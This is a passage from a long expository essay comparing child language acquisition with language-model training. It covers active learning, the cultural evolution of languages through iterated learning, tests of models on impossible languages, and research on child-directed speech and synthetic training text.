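Children turn towards things that interest them, pick them up, point at them and ask what they are. When a child calls a cow a dog, somebody often replies that it's a cow. Computer scientists call this active learning, because the learner chooses which examples to get answers about.

In principle, a child who can ask questions needs far less data than one who can only listen. Suppose a row of 1,000 shades runs from blue to green, and a child wants to know exactly where people stop saying "blue". The child can point to the middle shade and ask what it is called. The answer rules out half the row, and each further question can halve what is left, so ten questions are enough. A child who can only wait for people to name shades at random would need about 1,500 remarks on average before somebody had named the two shades on either side of the boundary.

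Real language rarely contains such neat questions, and babies can't ask any in their first year, but they can choose where to look. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how the psychologist Chen Yu fits babies and their parents with eye trackers and watches them play in a laboratory built like an apartment. In a 2012 study, Yu and Linda Smith found that toddlers were more likely to learn an object's name if the parent said it while the object was large and central in the toddler's view, often because the toddler was holding it.

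Responses from other people also matter. In *Goo goo ga ga is more than just baby talk*, Adkins (2026) reports on a review of decades of research on babies' first sounds. Babies made more sounds, and more speech-like ones, when adults responded immediately, and copying the baby's own sounds worked best. These findings show that responses change how babies practise, but they don't show how many words babies would need to hear without those responses.

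A 2003 experiment by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues comes closer to measuring the benefit of interaction. American nine-month-olds spent about five hours over several weeks with Mandarin speakers who read to them and played with them. Afterwards they could tell apart two Mandarin sounds about as well as babies in Taiwan. Other babies got the same material on video or as sound only, and showed no detectable learning. But a live person also holds a baby's attention better than a screen does, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the babies learned because someone responded to them and how much because they paid closer attention.

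Attempts to give language models a conversational partner have not produced similar gains. In 2025, the BabyLM organisers let entrants train a small model with help from a larger "teacher" model. The small model could read at most 100 million words, including the teacher's output. In the winning entry, the small model continued stories and the teacher scored the results for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tests, while GPT-2 got 55.4 from plain text alone and the best version of GPT-BERT got 63.0. The winner scored higher than GPT-2 on resemblance to human language processing, 20.8 to 17.1. For 2026, Choshen and colleagues announced that images and interaction would no longer have separate tracks.

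One difficulty is that such small models are very poor at conversation. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) reports that one of them, when asked what it liked to do in summer, repeated the question and then added that the months are hotter and colder. A teacher can't learn much from such an answer about what the model has misunderstood. The winning entry's teacher also gave only scores and never showed the small model what it should have written instead.

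Nobody has measured how much data active learning saves a child over years of ordinary life. This is hard to measure from recordings, even those from a camera worn on the child's head. Sam's camera recorded what he chose to look at, but his choices depended on what he already knew and wanted to find out, and a model trained on the same video has different gaps in its knowledge.

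## Languages that have evolved to be easy to learn

Part of the child's efficiency may come from the language itself, rather than from genes, senses or conversation. Every spoken language has passed through many generations of young learners, and forms that they couldn't pick up have tended to drop out of use. Children may therefore need to hear relatively few words partly because earlier children left them a language that can be learned from few words.

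### How difficult forms disappear

In *Language as shaped by the brain*, Christiansen and Chater (2008) argue that language and the brain suit each other almost entirely because languages adapted to the brain, since languages change much faster than genes. Danish and Hindi grew apart from a common ancestor in less than 7,000 years, whereas archaic humans took 100,000 to 200,000 years to evolve into modern ones. Languages adapt as easily learned forms spread and difficult ones die out.

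An irregular English past tense can survive by being common or by sharing a pattern with other verbs. Children hear "went" constantly. "Slept", "wept" and "kept" are less common, but a child who knows two of them can almost guess the third. "Lay", as the past tense of "lie", has neither advantage, and many adults get it wrong.

Word order seems to reflect the limits of memory. English speakers tend to put long phrases after short ones, while Japanese speakers tend to put them before. Because verbs come in different places in the two languages, each order reduces how much people have to keep in mind during a sentence.

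This account still needs biology. De Ruiter and Levinson (2008), in *A biological infrastructure for communication underlies the cultural evolution of languages*, object that if languages had only adapted to a large primate brain, other primates should have complex languages too. They think people evolved a specialised cognitive architecture for communication. Culture could then have fitted the details of each language to that architecture.

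### Learning from other learners

Researchers study this process in a simplified form called iterated learning. One learner hears some expressions, guesses what language they come from, and uses that guess to produce new expressions. The next learner hears only those, and so on.

In simulations from the late 1990s, the first learner received random pairings of words and meanings. Over generations of learners, the languages became compositional, which means that the parts of an expression had meanings of their own. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, gives the example "cyan pentagon". The phrase doesn't occur in Google's collection of scanned books, but anyone who knows the two words can understand it.

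The languages changed because each learner heard only part of them. An arbitrary name disappears as soon as one learner fails to hear it, but a pattern can survive because learners can use it to work out the names they didn't hear. Up to a point, compositionality evolved faster when learners heard less. The small amount of speech children hear may therefore be one reason languages are regular enough to be learned from so little.

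Regular structure can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a language has names for moving shapes, with ten colours, ten shapes and ten movements. If every combination has an unrelated name, the learner has to hear all 1,000 names. If each name has one syllable for the colour, one for the shape and one for the movement, 28 well-chosen examples are enough: one to start from and 27 that each change a single feature.

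### Where the chain ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when the learners follow Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a possible language and d is the speech the learner has heard. The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gives that language before hearing anything, and the posterior, P(h | d), is the probability the learner gives it after hearing the speech. P(d | h) is how probable the speech would be if people spoke that language, and P(d) is how probable it is averaged over all the languages. In the simplest version, the learner picks a language at random, with each language's chance of being picked equal to its posterior.

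If all learners share the same prior, the chance that a learner speaks a particular language converges along the chain to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke and however much speech each learner heard. This fails only when learners can never move from one language to another.

To see why, suppose that one generation's languages already follow the prior. The next generation then hears speech d with probability P(d), and the chance that a learner in it picks h is

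Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over everything the learner might hear. The distribution therefore stays the same from then on. Chains that start elsewhere move towards it because every learner applies the prior again, while the influence of the first speaker fades.

An example with two languages, A and B, shows how quickly this can happen. As in one of Griffiths and Kalish's illustrations, learners give A a prior probability of 60 percent, the two languages agree half the time, and speakers make a mistake 5 percent of the time. Each learner hears one remark. If the first speaker uses B, the possibilities are as follows:

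| What the learner hears | How often | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| A remark that fits both languages equally well | 50% | 60% |
| A remark that fits B better | 47.5% | 7.3% |
| A remark that fits A better, by mistake | 2.5% | 96.6% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 36 percent chance that the learner picks A. If the speaker uses A instead, the chance is 76 percent. When the first speaker uses B, the chance that the learner picks A over five successive generations is 36, 50, 56, 58 and 59 percent. When the first speaker uses A, it is 76, 66, 63, 61 and 60 percent.

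If each learner instead chooses the most probable language, then with the same numbers, learners far down the chain speak A about 95 percent of the time. They would do so even if the prior for A were only 51 percent, because a learner who hears a remark that fits both languages would still always choose A. Culture can therefore turn a weak bias into a nearly universal feature of languages. In a similar model by Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, the regular languages that learners preferred became even more dominant when each learner heard less.

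The prior also determines how much evidence a learner needs. If learners give a language a prior of one in a million, the speech they hear has to favour it by a factor of about a million, or 20 bits, before it becomes as likely as all the others together. If the prior is one in eight, about 3 bits are enough. If a community's language changed from the first kind to the second, every later child would need about 17 fewer bits of evidence, without any change in the children themselves.

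Griffiths and Kalish include memory limits, general habits of learning and knowledge from other areas in this prior, so it need not be innate or consist of knowledge of grammar. Kirby describes simulations in which genes for a language preference evolved alongside the languages. Nearly everyone ended up speaking the same type of language, with only a very weak inborn preference for it, whether the first learners had no preference or could learn only one type. A strong preference brought no further benefit because culture had already amplified the weak one. So a small genetic contribution could have had a large effect on how easy languages are to learn.

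### Chains of people

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested these ideas on university students. Each student learned an "alien" language with written words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in one of three colours, moving horizontally, bouncing or spiralling.

The first student in each chain received random strings of two to four syllables. The student saw 14 of the pictures with their words, six times each, then typed a word for each of the 27 pictures. Those answers became the next student's language, and that student trained on a new random selection of 14 pictures. The researchers ran four chains of ten students. The students thought they were copying the aliens' words as well as they could, and none guessed that the words came from another participant.

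The languages became much easier to learn. Towards the end of some chains, students reproduced all 27 answers exactly, including the 13 they had never seen. But the languages had lost most of their words. One had no way to mention colour. It used "tuge" for everything that moved horizontally and "poi" for everything that spiralled, and had separate words only for the three bouncing shapes.

In a second experiment with four new chains, the researchers blocked this solution. If a student had used one word for several pictures, the next student saw that word with only one of them. These languages kept more words, and the words came to be made of parts. In one language, nearly every word had a part for colour, one for shape and one for movement.

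The table below compares the two experiments. The copying error is 0 if a student's words match the previous student's exactly and 1 if they are completely different. The structure score measures how strongly similar words tend to go with similar pictures, in standard deviations above what assigning the words to pictures at random would give.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
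| Different words at the start | 27 | 27 |
| Different words after ten generations, by chain | 2, 4, 5, 4 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |
| Average fall in copying error | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Average rise in structure score | 5.6 | 6.8 |

The students already spoke languages with compositional structure, so they may have imposed familiar patterns on the alien words. That can't be the whole explanation, because similar students produced very different kinds of language in the two experiments. *Language evolution in the lab* (2016) reports on chains of children and adults. The children's languages also became easier to learn, but their structure did not increase significantly. This is a weakness in the evidence, because children do most of the language learning in real life.

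### Why people also need to communicate

A language with one word for everything is the easiest to learn, so ease of learning alone can't explain why real languages are so expressive. The 2008 experiment used a filter as an artificial substitute for the need to be understood. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) used actual communication instead.

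In one experiment, two people learned a small language for pictures of shapes with different textures, then took turns naming a picture so that the other could pick it out. Each new pair learned the words that one member of the previous pair had ended up using. Over the generations, the words came to have one part for shape and another for texture. When the same two people kept playing, with no new learners, they mostly kept a separate, unrelated word for each picture. Simulated learners with a general preference for simple languages produced the same results. Learnable and expressive structure appeared only when the learners had to communicate and new learners kept arriving.

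New learners may not be essential, however. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, had groups of four talk in changing pairs about a growing set of things. Their languages became compositional although nobody joined or left. The pairs in the 2015 experiment could memorise their words because they had one partner and a small, fixed set of pictures. Memorising is harder in a larger group with more to talk about. Some of the regularity that helps children may therefore come from adults' need to agree with one another.

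### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Deaf people in Nicaragua created a new language recently enough for researchers to follow its development. As Kirby describes it, deaf children in hearing families each invented their own gestures at home. When a school brought many of them together, they began to agree on common signs. Later groups of children learned those signs from earlier groups and changed them in the process.

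One change was in how signers described movement. Hearing people who gesture while talking tend to show the manner and path of a movement at once, for example by circling a hand as it travels to show something rolling. Later groups of signers began to use one sign for the manner, followed by another for the path. Signers can then combine any manner and path they know, so a child can understand combinations they haven't seen before.

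A laboratory experiment produced something similar. Hearing people who knew no sign language improvised gestures for 16 animations of a ball, which combined four manners of movement with four paths. Nearly all of them showed manner and path at the same time. Their gestures were then passed down chains of people, each learning from the one before, and in some chains people came to show manner and path separately.

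The school also gave the children more people to sign with and more to talk about, which could have added structure to the language even without new learners. But the Nicaraguan case still shows that children can inherit structure that the first signers did not have.

### Whether language models get the same benefit

Developers train models on the same languages that children learn. If regular grammar reduces the data both learners need by the same factor, the ratio between the two amounts doesn't change. The history of languages can explain part of the gap only if languages suit people better than they suit neural networks.

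Suppose children would need ten times as many words to learn a less natural language, and models would need twice as many. Natural language's better fit to people would then account for a factor of five in the gap. If both needed ten times as many words, that fit would account for none of the gap.

Language models probably benefit from only some of the features that make languages easy for people to learn. Kirby thinks any reasonable learning system may share the preference for simple patterns behind his results, in which case networks would benefit from regularity too. But a language model can look back over thousands of words exactly, so it gains little from a word order that spares a listener's short memory. A chain of networks would pull a language towards the networks' own biases, and *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the same theory to study language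 models trained on model output.

### Tests with impossible languages

Experiments with "impossible" languages test whether language models, too, learn human languages more easily. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions that no community would be expected to speak. The models learned ordinary English faster. This suggests that networks share some of the biases that shaped human languages, in which case those biases would explain less of the data-efficiency gap between children and models.

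Bowers and Mitchell consider the hardest of the altered languages unfair tests. Hunter raised a different objection in 2025, that Kallini and colleagues did not compare the impossible languages with languages based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. That comparison matters because people readily learn rules about phrases, such as the one that moves "can" in the question about the crying boy. A test of whether networks share this preference would compare how easily they learn a rule about phrases and an equally simple rule about counting words.

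The results of later experiments disagree. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2 model reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 when the rule for negation depended on whether a count was odd or even, and 1.81 when the text was reversed. Reversing a sentence removes no information, so an ideal learner should eventually predict reversed text just as well. But the researchers trained only one model on each version. The loss of 0.83 is also extremely low, since in the usual units it means a perplexity of about 2.3, compared with nearly 20 for McCoy and Griffiths' networks on speech to children. Probably the text was very repetitive or the model had memorised much of it.

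*Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the tests to languages from several families. It found some human-like biases, but the models learned some impossible languages at least as easily as some real ones. How easily a network learns a language may therefore depend as much on the differences between real languages as on whether people could learn the language at all. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) concludes that models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

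Measurements of how people learn such languages are even scarcer. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) criticises Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages as arbitrary, because it isn't based on a measure of how far each one departs from human language. The evidence from people that the paper describes is limited to a decrease in activity in the brain's language networks when they process impossible structures, which doesn't show how many more words a child would need to learn such a language.

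The experiments suggest that networks share some but not all human biases, so languages probably suit children somewhat better than they suit models. The difference is most likely to matter for rules that are rarely evident in ordinary speech. It could be fairly small for common grammar, since the best BabyLM models came close to adult scores after training on 100 million words.

Researchers could estimate its size by teaching people and networks the random language from the start of a laboratory chain and the structured one from the end, then comparing how much the structure helped each learner. Even a large difference would explain little of the wider gap in everyday knowledge, because speakers can make a verb regular but can't change how a ball rolls to make it easier to learn. The exceptions are things people invented, such as number systems and words for relatives, which can become simpler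 as one generation learns them from another.

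## Speech addressed to children, and teaching

Children learn language from people who can adjust what they say to the child in front of them. A parent who says "Look, a doggy!" has picked one word out of tens of thousands and said it when the child can see what it refers to. If adults do this often enough, a child receives a selected sample of the language, roughly in order of difficulty. A learner might gain far more from 20 million words chosen this way than from 20 million words of ordinary text, in which case much of the child's efficiency would be due to the adults.

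### How adults talk to small children

A 2022 review, *The function and evolution of child-directed communication*, describes speech to children as having short utterances, a small vocabulary, and many questions, repetitions and diminutives such as "doggy". Adults also tend to repeat themselves with small changes, as in "Put it in the box. Put the ball in the box. In the box." Linguists call these sequences variation sets.

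Speech to children differs greatly from other English. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts of speech to children with other kinds of English. Sentences averaged 4.6 words in speech to children, 9.3 in conversations between adults and 20 in Wikipedia. Speech to children was also more repetitive. The number of different three-word sequences was 42 percent of the total, compared with 72 percent for Wikipedia.

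How much this helps is less clear. The 2022 review links frequent repetition to better word comprehension, and variation sets to better language outcomes at home and in experiments. But a 2024 survey by Vera Kempe and colleagues, which Padovani's team cites, found that most of the demonstrated benefits concern the melody of speech and the ability to tell one style of speech from another. It found little evidence of benefits for grammar and word meaning.

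### Natural pedagogy

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed in 2009 that people are adapted to teach and to be taught, a theory they call natural pedagogy. On their account, babies recognise signals that somebody is addressing them, such as eye contact, a sing-song voice or their own name. Babies then expect the person to show them something, and assume that what they learn applies to other things of the same kind. If an adult catches a child's eye and cracks a nut with a stone, the child should learn how to open nuts of that kind, not just what this adult did with this nut.

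Such an assumption would save a lot of data, because one demonstration could replace many observations. In an experiment by Csibra and Atsushi Senju, six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to a toy only if she had first looked at them or greeted them in the voice people use with babies. But Szufnarowska and colleagues later found that babies also followed the adult's gaze if she had shivered instead. The greeting may therefore work by attracting the baby's attention rather than by signalling the start of a lesson.

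### How few examples a teacher needs

In the row of 1,000 shades from blue to green, a child needed about 1,500 random remarks, or ten questions, to find where blue ends. A teacher who knows the answer can show the child with only two examples, the last blue shade and the first green one.

Those two examples are enough only for a learner who already assumes that the row has a single boundary. Without that assumption, a learner would know the names of two shades and nothing about the other 998.

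Sometimes the learner also has to realise that somebody chose the examples. Suppose people use "turquoise" for shades 451 to 550, and a teacher points to those two end shades and calls them both turquoise. There are 203,401 unbroken stretches of the row that contain both. If the learner considered every stretch equally likely beforehand, the right conclusion depends on where the learner thinks the examples came from:

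| What the learner assumes about the two examples | Chance given to the correct stretch |
|---|---|
| Somebody picked shades at random from the whole row and named them | 1 in 203,401 |
| Somebody picked at random among the turquoise shades | About 1 in 11,000 |
| A teacher picked the most informative pair | Close to certain |

Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths described this kind of inference in 2014, in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, with two linked equations:

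P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Here h is a possible meaning, d is the set of examples, P(h) is again the prior, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right meaning, and α sets the strength of that preference. The learner infers which meaning would have led a teacher to choose those examples. Each equation depends on the other, so solving them means alternating between the two until the answers stop changing.

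If a learner assumes that examples of turquoise are picked at random from the shades the word covers, the two shades at the ends of that range will make the learner most confident of the right range, so a good teacher picks them. A learner who knows that the teacher chooses this way can rule out every longer range, because a teacher with a longer one in mind would have picked shades further apart. Adults behave roughly like this. In a similar game with a hidden rectangle, teachers marked points near opposite corners, and learners who knew that a teacher had chosen the points drew tighter rectangles around them.

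Ordinary pretraining includes no such step, so two carefully chosen examples count for about as much as two random ones.

Trusting a teacher can also lead children to explore less. In 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions, including a squeaker and a light. For some children, an adult demonstrated the squeaker as if she were explaining how the toy worked. Others saw her set it off by accident or saw no demonstration. The children who were taught played with the toy for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions. This is sensible if they assumed that the teacher was helpful and would have shown them any other functions. Teaching therefore reduces the data children need to learn what the teacher covers, but can make them less likely to discover the rest.

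### Children whom adults seldom address

In some communities, adults say little to babies. If children can learn language from so few words mainly because people tailor their speech to them, children in these communities should start talking late.

In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) studied ten children aged two months to three years in a farming community in southern Mexico. Tseltal mothers carry their babies on their backs for much of the day and rarely treat them as partners in conversation. The researchers recorded each child at home for 9 to 11 hours and transcribed nine randomly chosen five-minute clips per child. On average, people spoke to the child for 3.63 minutes an hour and to somebody else within the child's hearing for 21 minutes an hour. According to *Early Language Experience in a Papuan Community*, the Tseltal children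 had about a third as much speech addressed to them as North American children do.

*Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports similar rates in other small communities, among the Shipibo-Konibo of Peru and on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea.

| Community | Speech to the child (minutes an hour) | Speech to others that the child could hear (minutes an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Tseltal, Mexico | 3.6 | 21.1 |
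| Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea | 3.1 | 35.9 |
| Shipibo-Konibo, Peru | 3.9 | 16.3 |

For speech addressed to children among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, Casillas's team cites a maximum of 4.8 minutes an hour, while other estimates are as low as half a minute. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as speech. In *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) found that including background, overlapping and wordless vocal sounds quadrupled the estimate of a Tsimane child's total input, compared with counting only near and clear speech.

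The Tseltal children showed no obvious delay in learning to speak. Western children typically start babbling in clear syllables at about seven months, say their first words at about a year and combine words soon after 18 months. In the Tseltal recordings, speech-like sounds rose from 9 percent of vocalisations before six months to 58 percent at around one year, compared with about 60 percent in an American sample at that age. All five children aged 14 months or older combined words. Most Tseltal children are competent speakers by five.

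These measures are coarse, and with only ten children of different ages, the study could easily miss a delay of a few months. Casillas's team also did not measure vocabulary size, which is more sensitive to what a child hears than the age of the first word is. Still, these children received a third as much directed speech and did not take nearly three times as long to begin talking.

The Tseltal children heard a lot of speech overall, though most of it was addressed to others. At Dupoux's figure of 400 milliseconds a word, the 3.63 minutes addressed to them is about 540 words, which would add up to roughly 7 million by age three. Including speech to others brings the total to nearly 50 million. The real counts would be lower because Tseltal words are often longer than English ones. Children who can learn from overheard speech would have plenty to learn from.

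In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) tested whether Tseltal infants aged 5 to 15 months who could not yet walk understood words. An infant sat on the mother's lap in front of two pictures. The mother, with her eyes closed, repeated a sentence naming one of them, and a camera recorded where the infant looked. For the 21 infants in the first experiment, the share of looking time spent on a picture was on average 11 percentage points higher when the mother named it than when she named the other one. At 14 to 16 months the difference was 25 points, close to the 29 points an earlier study found in American infants.

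The second experiment used four Tseltal greeting terms, which depend on the age and sex of the person greeted. Nobody uses them to greet a baby, so an infant can learn them only by overhearing. The infants tended to look at the right face, but the evidence is weaker than for the nouns. Eleven of 15 infants had positive scores, but the average was not statistically significant. A second analysis, which used more of the trials, gave a highly significant result, but it counted looking time in slices of a fiftieth of a second. Slices from a single glance are hardly independent, so the result is less certain than it looks.

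Children may still learn words better from speech addressed to them than from speech they overhear. Toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan village heard 55 utterances an hour addressed to them, while toddlers in Chicago heard 605. The variety of words addressed to the Yucatec children at 24 months predicted their vocabulary at 35 months. Foushee and Srinivasan note that nobody has found such a link for the amount of speech a child could overhear. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech*, Casillas cautions that the Tseltal results don't mean directed speech is unimportant.

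Children may also learn what to pay attention to. Scientific American reports preliminary data from the psychologist Laura Shneidman in which American children remembered more from speech addressed to them, while Mayan children remembered new information from both addressed and overheard speech. If this is right, children learn to prefer lessons partly from the way adults treat them. The finding needn't contradict natural pedagogy, since even 3.63 minutes an hour adds up to about 44 minutes of addressed speech in a twelve-hour day. But much of this speech is probably not teaching. Earlier ethnographic work suggests that Tseltal adults mostly speak to infants to manage them, with phrases such as "don't cry", and seldom name things for them.

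### Language models trained on speech to children

A language model can't follow an adult's gaze, so training one on transcripts tests only whether the words make unusually good learning material. The first prominent result suggested that they do. In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small model called BabyBERTa on 5 million words of American speech to children. It did about as well as RoBERTa, which is trained on 30 billion words, on Zorro, a grammar test the team designed. Zorro works like BLiMP but uses simpler words that occur in speech to children.

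Later studies that compared child-directed speech with other kinds of text have mostly been less favourable to it. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on five collections of about 29 million words, holding some back for validation. One was the English part of CHILDES, the main archive of transcribed conversations with children. They tested grammar with Zorro, and word meaning by how well the models' similarity scores for pairs of words correlated with people's ratings.

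| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | RoBERTa, grammar | GPT-2, word similarity (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children (CHILDES) | 78% | 58% | 0.24 |
| Wikipedia | 78% | 61% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81% | 63% | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 83% | 59% | 0.42 |
| Synthetic conversations (TinyDialogues) | 78% | 79% | 0.42 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | |

Real conversations with children came last or nearly last in every column. Feng and colleagues conclude that children's advantage probably comes from a much more efficient way of learning rather than from especially good data. The transcripts were at a disadvantage, though, because they contain errors and broken-off sentences and cover a narrower range of subjects than the other collections. About 90 percent of them come from conversations with children aged two to five.

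A test can also favour the kind of text a model was trained on. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, point out that 40 percent of the English utterances addressed to children are questions, and that part of the advantage of models trained on such language on the Zorro test comes from sentence pairs with questions. To compare models more fairly, they built a test of verb agreement in which all the nouns and verbs occurred in both training collections and ranged from common to rare. In one item, a model should give "enjoys" a higher probability after "The painter in front of the waiter" than after "The painters in front of the waiter".

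They trained models on equal amounts of speech to children and Wikipedia text, between 2 and 4 million words depending on the language. Each model took two versions of the test, one with words chosen by their frequency in speech to children and the other with words chosen by their frequency in Wikipedia.

| Language | Trained on speech to children | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| English | 63% and 63% | 72% and 75% |
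| French | 78% and 67% | 86% and 88% |
| German | 73% and 69% | 83% and 82% |

Models trained on Wikipedia scored higher than models trained on speech to children in all three languages, even when the test used words chosen to suit speech to children. The researchers suspect that a model can get by with memorising common phrases if its training text is repetitive, but has to find a rule if the text is varied. Models that relied less on word frequency tended to score higher, but with so few models the correlation could be due to chance. The difference may also have a simpler cause. Speech to children contains few examples of the harder constructions in the test, because sentences of six words rarely have anything between the subject and the verb.

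For verbs, the results are slightly better for speech to children. An earlier study concluded that such speech lets a learner work out verb meanings without knowing much syntax. Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested this by shuffling the words within each sentence of the training text. The models then had to choose between a real sentence, such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool", and a version with "try" instead of "sit". With speech to children, shuffling lowered accuracy from 93 to 80 percent. The loss was one to three points greater with written text, but about the same with conversations between adults. The smaller loss therefore seems to come from spoken language in general.

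### Putting the lessons in order

Speech to children also becomes more complex as they grow, which might make it a natural curriculum. Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this by dividing the CHILDES conversations into five parts by the child's age and training GPT-2 on each part ten times before moving to the next. The model scored 75.6 percent on grammar when it went from the youngest children to the oldest, 77.6 percent in the reverse order and 76.9 percent in random order. These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. Word similarity scores also hardly changed.

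The result probably doesn't depend on the narrow range of difficulty in a collection made up mostly of conversations with two- to five-year-olds, because it was similar for synthetic conversations with children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15, where the range is much wider. A better objection is that the model trains ten times on one part before starting the next. It may forget the early parts, while a child keeps hearing simple sentences alongside the new ones. RoBERTa hardly learned anything when trained this way, whatever the order.

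Order mattered more within a conversation. Shuffling the lines of each CHILDES conversation lowered GPT-2's grammar score by a point and worsened its results on word meaning. A model presumably learns something from seeing an answer after its question. Models trained on video from infants' head cameras did better when they saw the video in order of the infants' age than in reverse, so developmental order may be more useful for vision than for language.

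### What one family's speech can teach

CHILDES combines conversations from many studies, whereas a child mostly hears one household. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used recordings from cameras worn by children in 20 English-speaking families. They trained separate models on each family's transcripts, which ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens, and other models on all 2.8 million tokens together.

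GPT-2 averaged 55 percent on grammar when trained on one family's speech and scored 67 percent when trained on speech from all 20 families. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 50 percent in both cases, the same as guessing. It did hardly better on a test of whether an invented animal has the properties of its kind.

This is very little text, about a seventh of what Frank's typical child hears by age three. Even so, the failure on everyday knowledge makes sense given what adults talk about at home. A parent rolling a ball to a toddler has no reason to explain that it will stop at the wall, because the toddler can see it. Adults choose their words for a child who shares the scene, so a model given only the transcript misses what the adult left unsaid.

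In October 2026, Feng and Frank measured how closely a model becomes attuned to one child's home. They trained a separate model on 100,000 words from each of 16 children and tested every model on unseen speech from all the children. A model's loss was 0.77 bits a word lower for its own child than for the others, so it gave the correct words about 1.7 times the probability on average. The advantage was smaller but remained in recordings made 6 to 12 months later.

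About 95 percent of this advantage came from words that the model had not seen in training, although these made up only 6 percent of the test. Another household uses different names and talks about different toys and foods. A simple program that only counts sequences of up to five words reproduced most of the pattern. The models differed little in grammar from one child to another. Mixing speech from several children made the models better at predicting the whole group's speech without clearly improving their grammar.

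A household gives its child a useful selection of the language, because the words the child hears are the ones needed at home. A model trained on web text has to handle writing by anyone on any subject, so some of the child's apparent efficiency comes from having a smaller task.

### Simple text written by larger models

Researchers can design synthetic text as training data, whereas adults don't plan their speech that way. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research used larger language models to write TinyStories, a huge collection of short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Models trained on it could write fluent and mostly consistent stories with fewer than 10 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-2's size. TinyDialogues, the synthetic collection in Feng's studies, applies the idea to conversation. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues around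 words that children of each age know, with varied situations and speakers.

In the 2024 comparison, TinyDialogues matched or beat real conversations with children on every measure, and RoBERTa scored 20 points higher on grammar when trained on it. In *Baby Scale*, scores on all four tests, including everyday knowledge, rose steadily as the researchers increased the synthetic text from 10 to 200 million words. But even the smallest synthetic collection was more than three times as large as all 20 families' speech combined, so it is hard to separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of its amount.

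Feng and Frank's later study compared equal amounts of real speech and synthetic dialogue, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. Real speech usually gave better results on grammar, and synthetic dialogue on word similarity. With the larger amounts, much of the grammar advantage came from a single phenomenon, the rules for words like "ever", which can follow "only Sarah would" but not "even Sarah would".

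In 2025, Ivan Lee and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick generated text at different reading levels and found that small models learned about as well from adult-level text as from simplified text. Models learned more easily from text with fewer different short word sequences, and this predicted learning better than reading level did. The success of TinyStories therefore doesn't show that text is easier to learn from because it is childlike.

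Counting only the words a learner receives also understates the data involved, because it leaves out what the teacher learned from. GPT-4 could write a good dialogue for a two-year-old only because its developers had trained it on an enormous amount of human writing. A small model that learns from 30 million words of this synthetic text uses little data itself, but it benefits from GPT-4's much larger training run. A child with a parent is in a similar position, since the parent spent decades learning the language.

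### How much curation explains

The model experiments allow two interpretations. Adults may do little to make language easier to learn, or their help may be useful only to a learner equipped to use it. GPT-2 can't see the things a speaker mentions, and it can't tell that anyone is addressing it or why the speaker chose one example over another. We would expect its poor results with transcripts under either interpretation.

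Children are a better test because the speech is meant for them. The Tseltal children heard a third as much of it as North American children and reached the early milestones at about the usual age. The delays that researchers do report are modest. In one American study, two-year-olds from poorer families were six months behind children from richer ones, and the researchers attributed this to how much speech adults addressed to the children. Even if they were right about the cause, the children with more directed speech took only a quarter less time, reaching at 18 months the level that the others reached at 24. That difference is far smaller than the data gap between children and language models, which is a factor of thousands.

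The best reply is that a little well-chosen speech to a child may have a large effect. Perhaps 44 minutes a day is enough to get a child started, after which more directed speech adds little and the child learns the rest from overheard speech. Nobody can rule this out by studying children who receive no directed speech, since a child whom nobody addressed would be severely neglected. But if the weak result on Tseltal greeting terms holds up, infants learn at least some words without help from directed speech.

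Curation therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap for a first language. It seems to matter more for vocabulary than for grammar, and adults may help more by naming what the child is looking at than by using simpler sentences.

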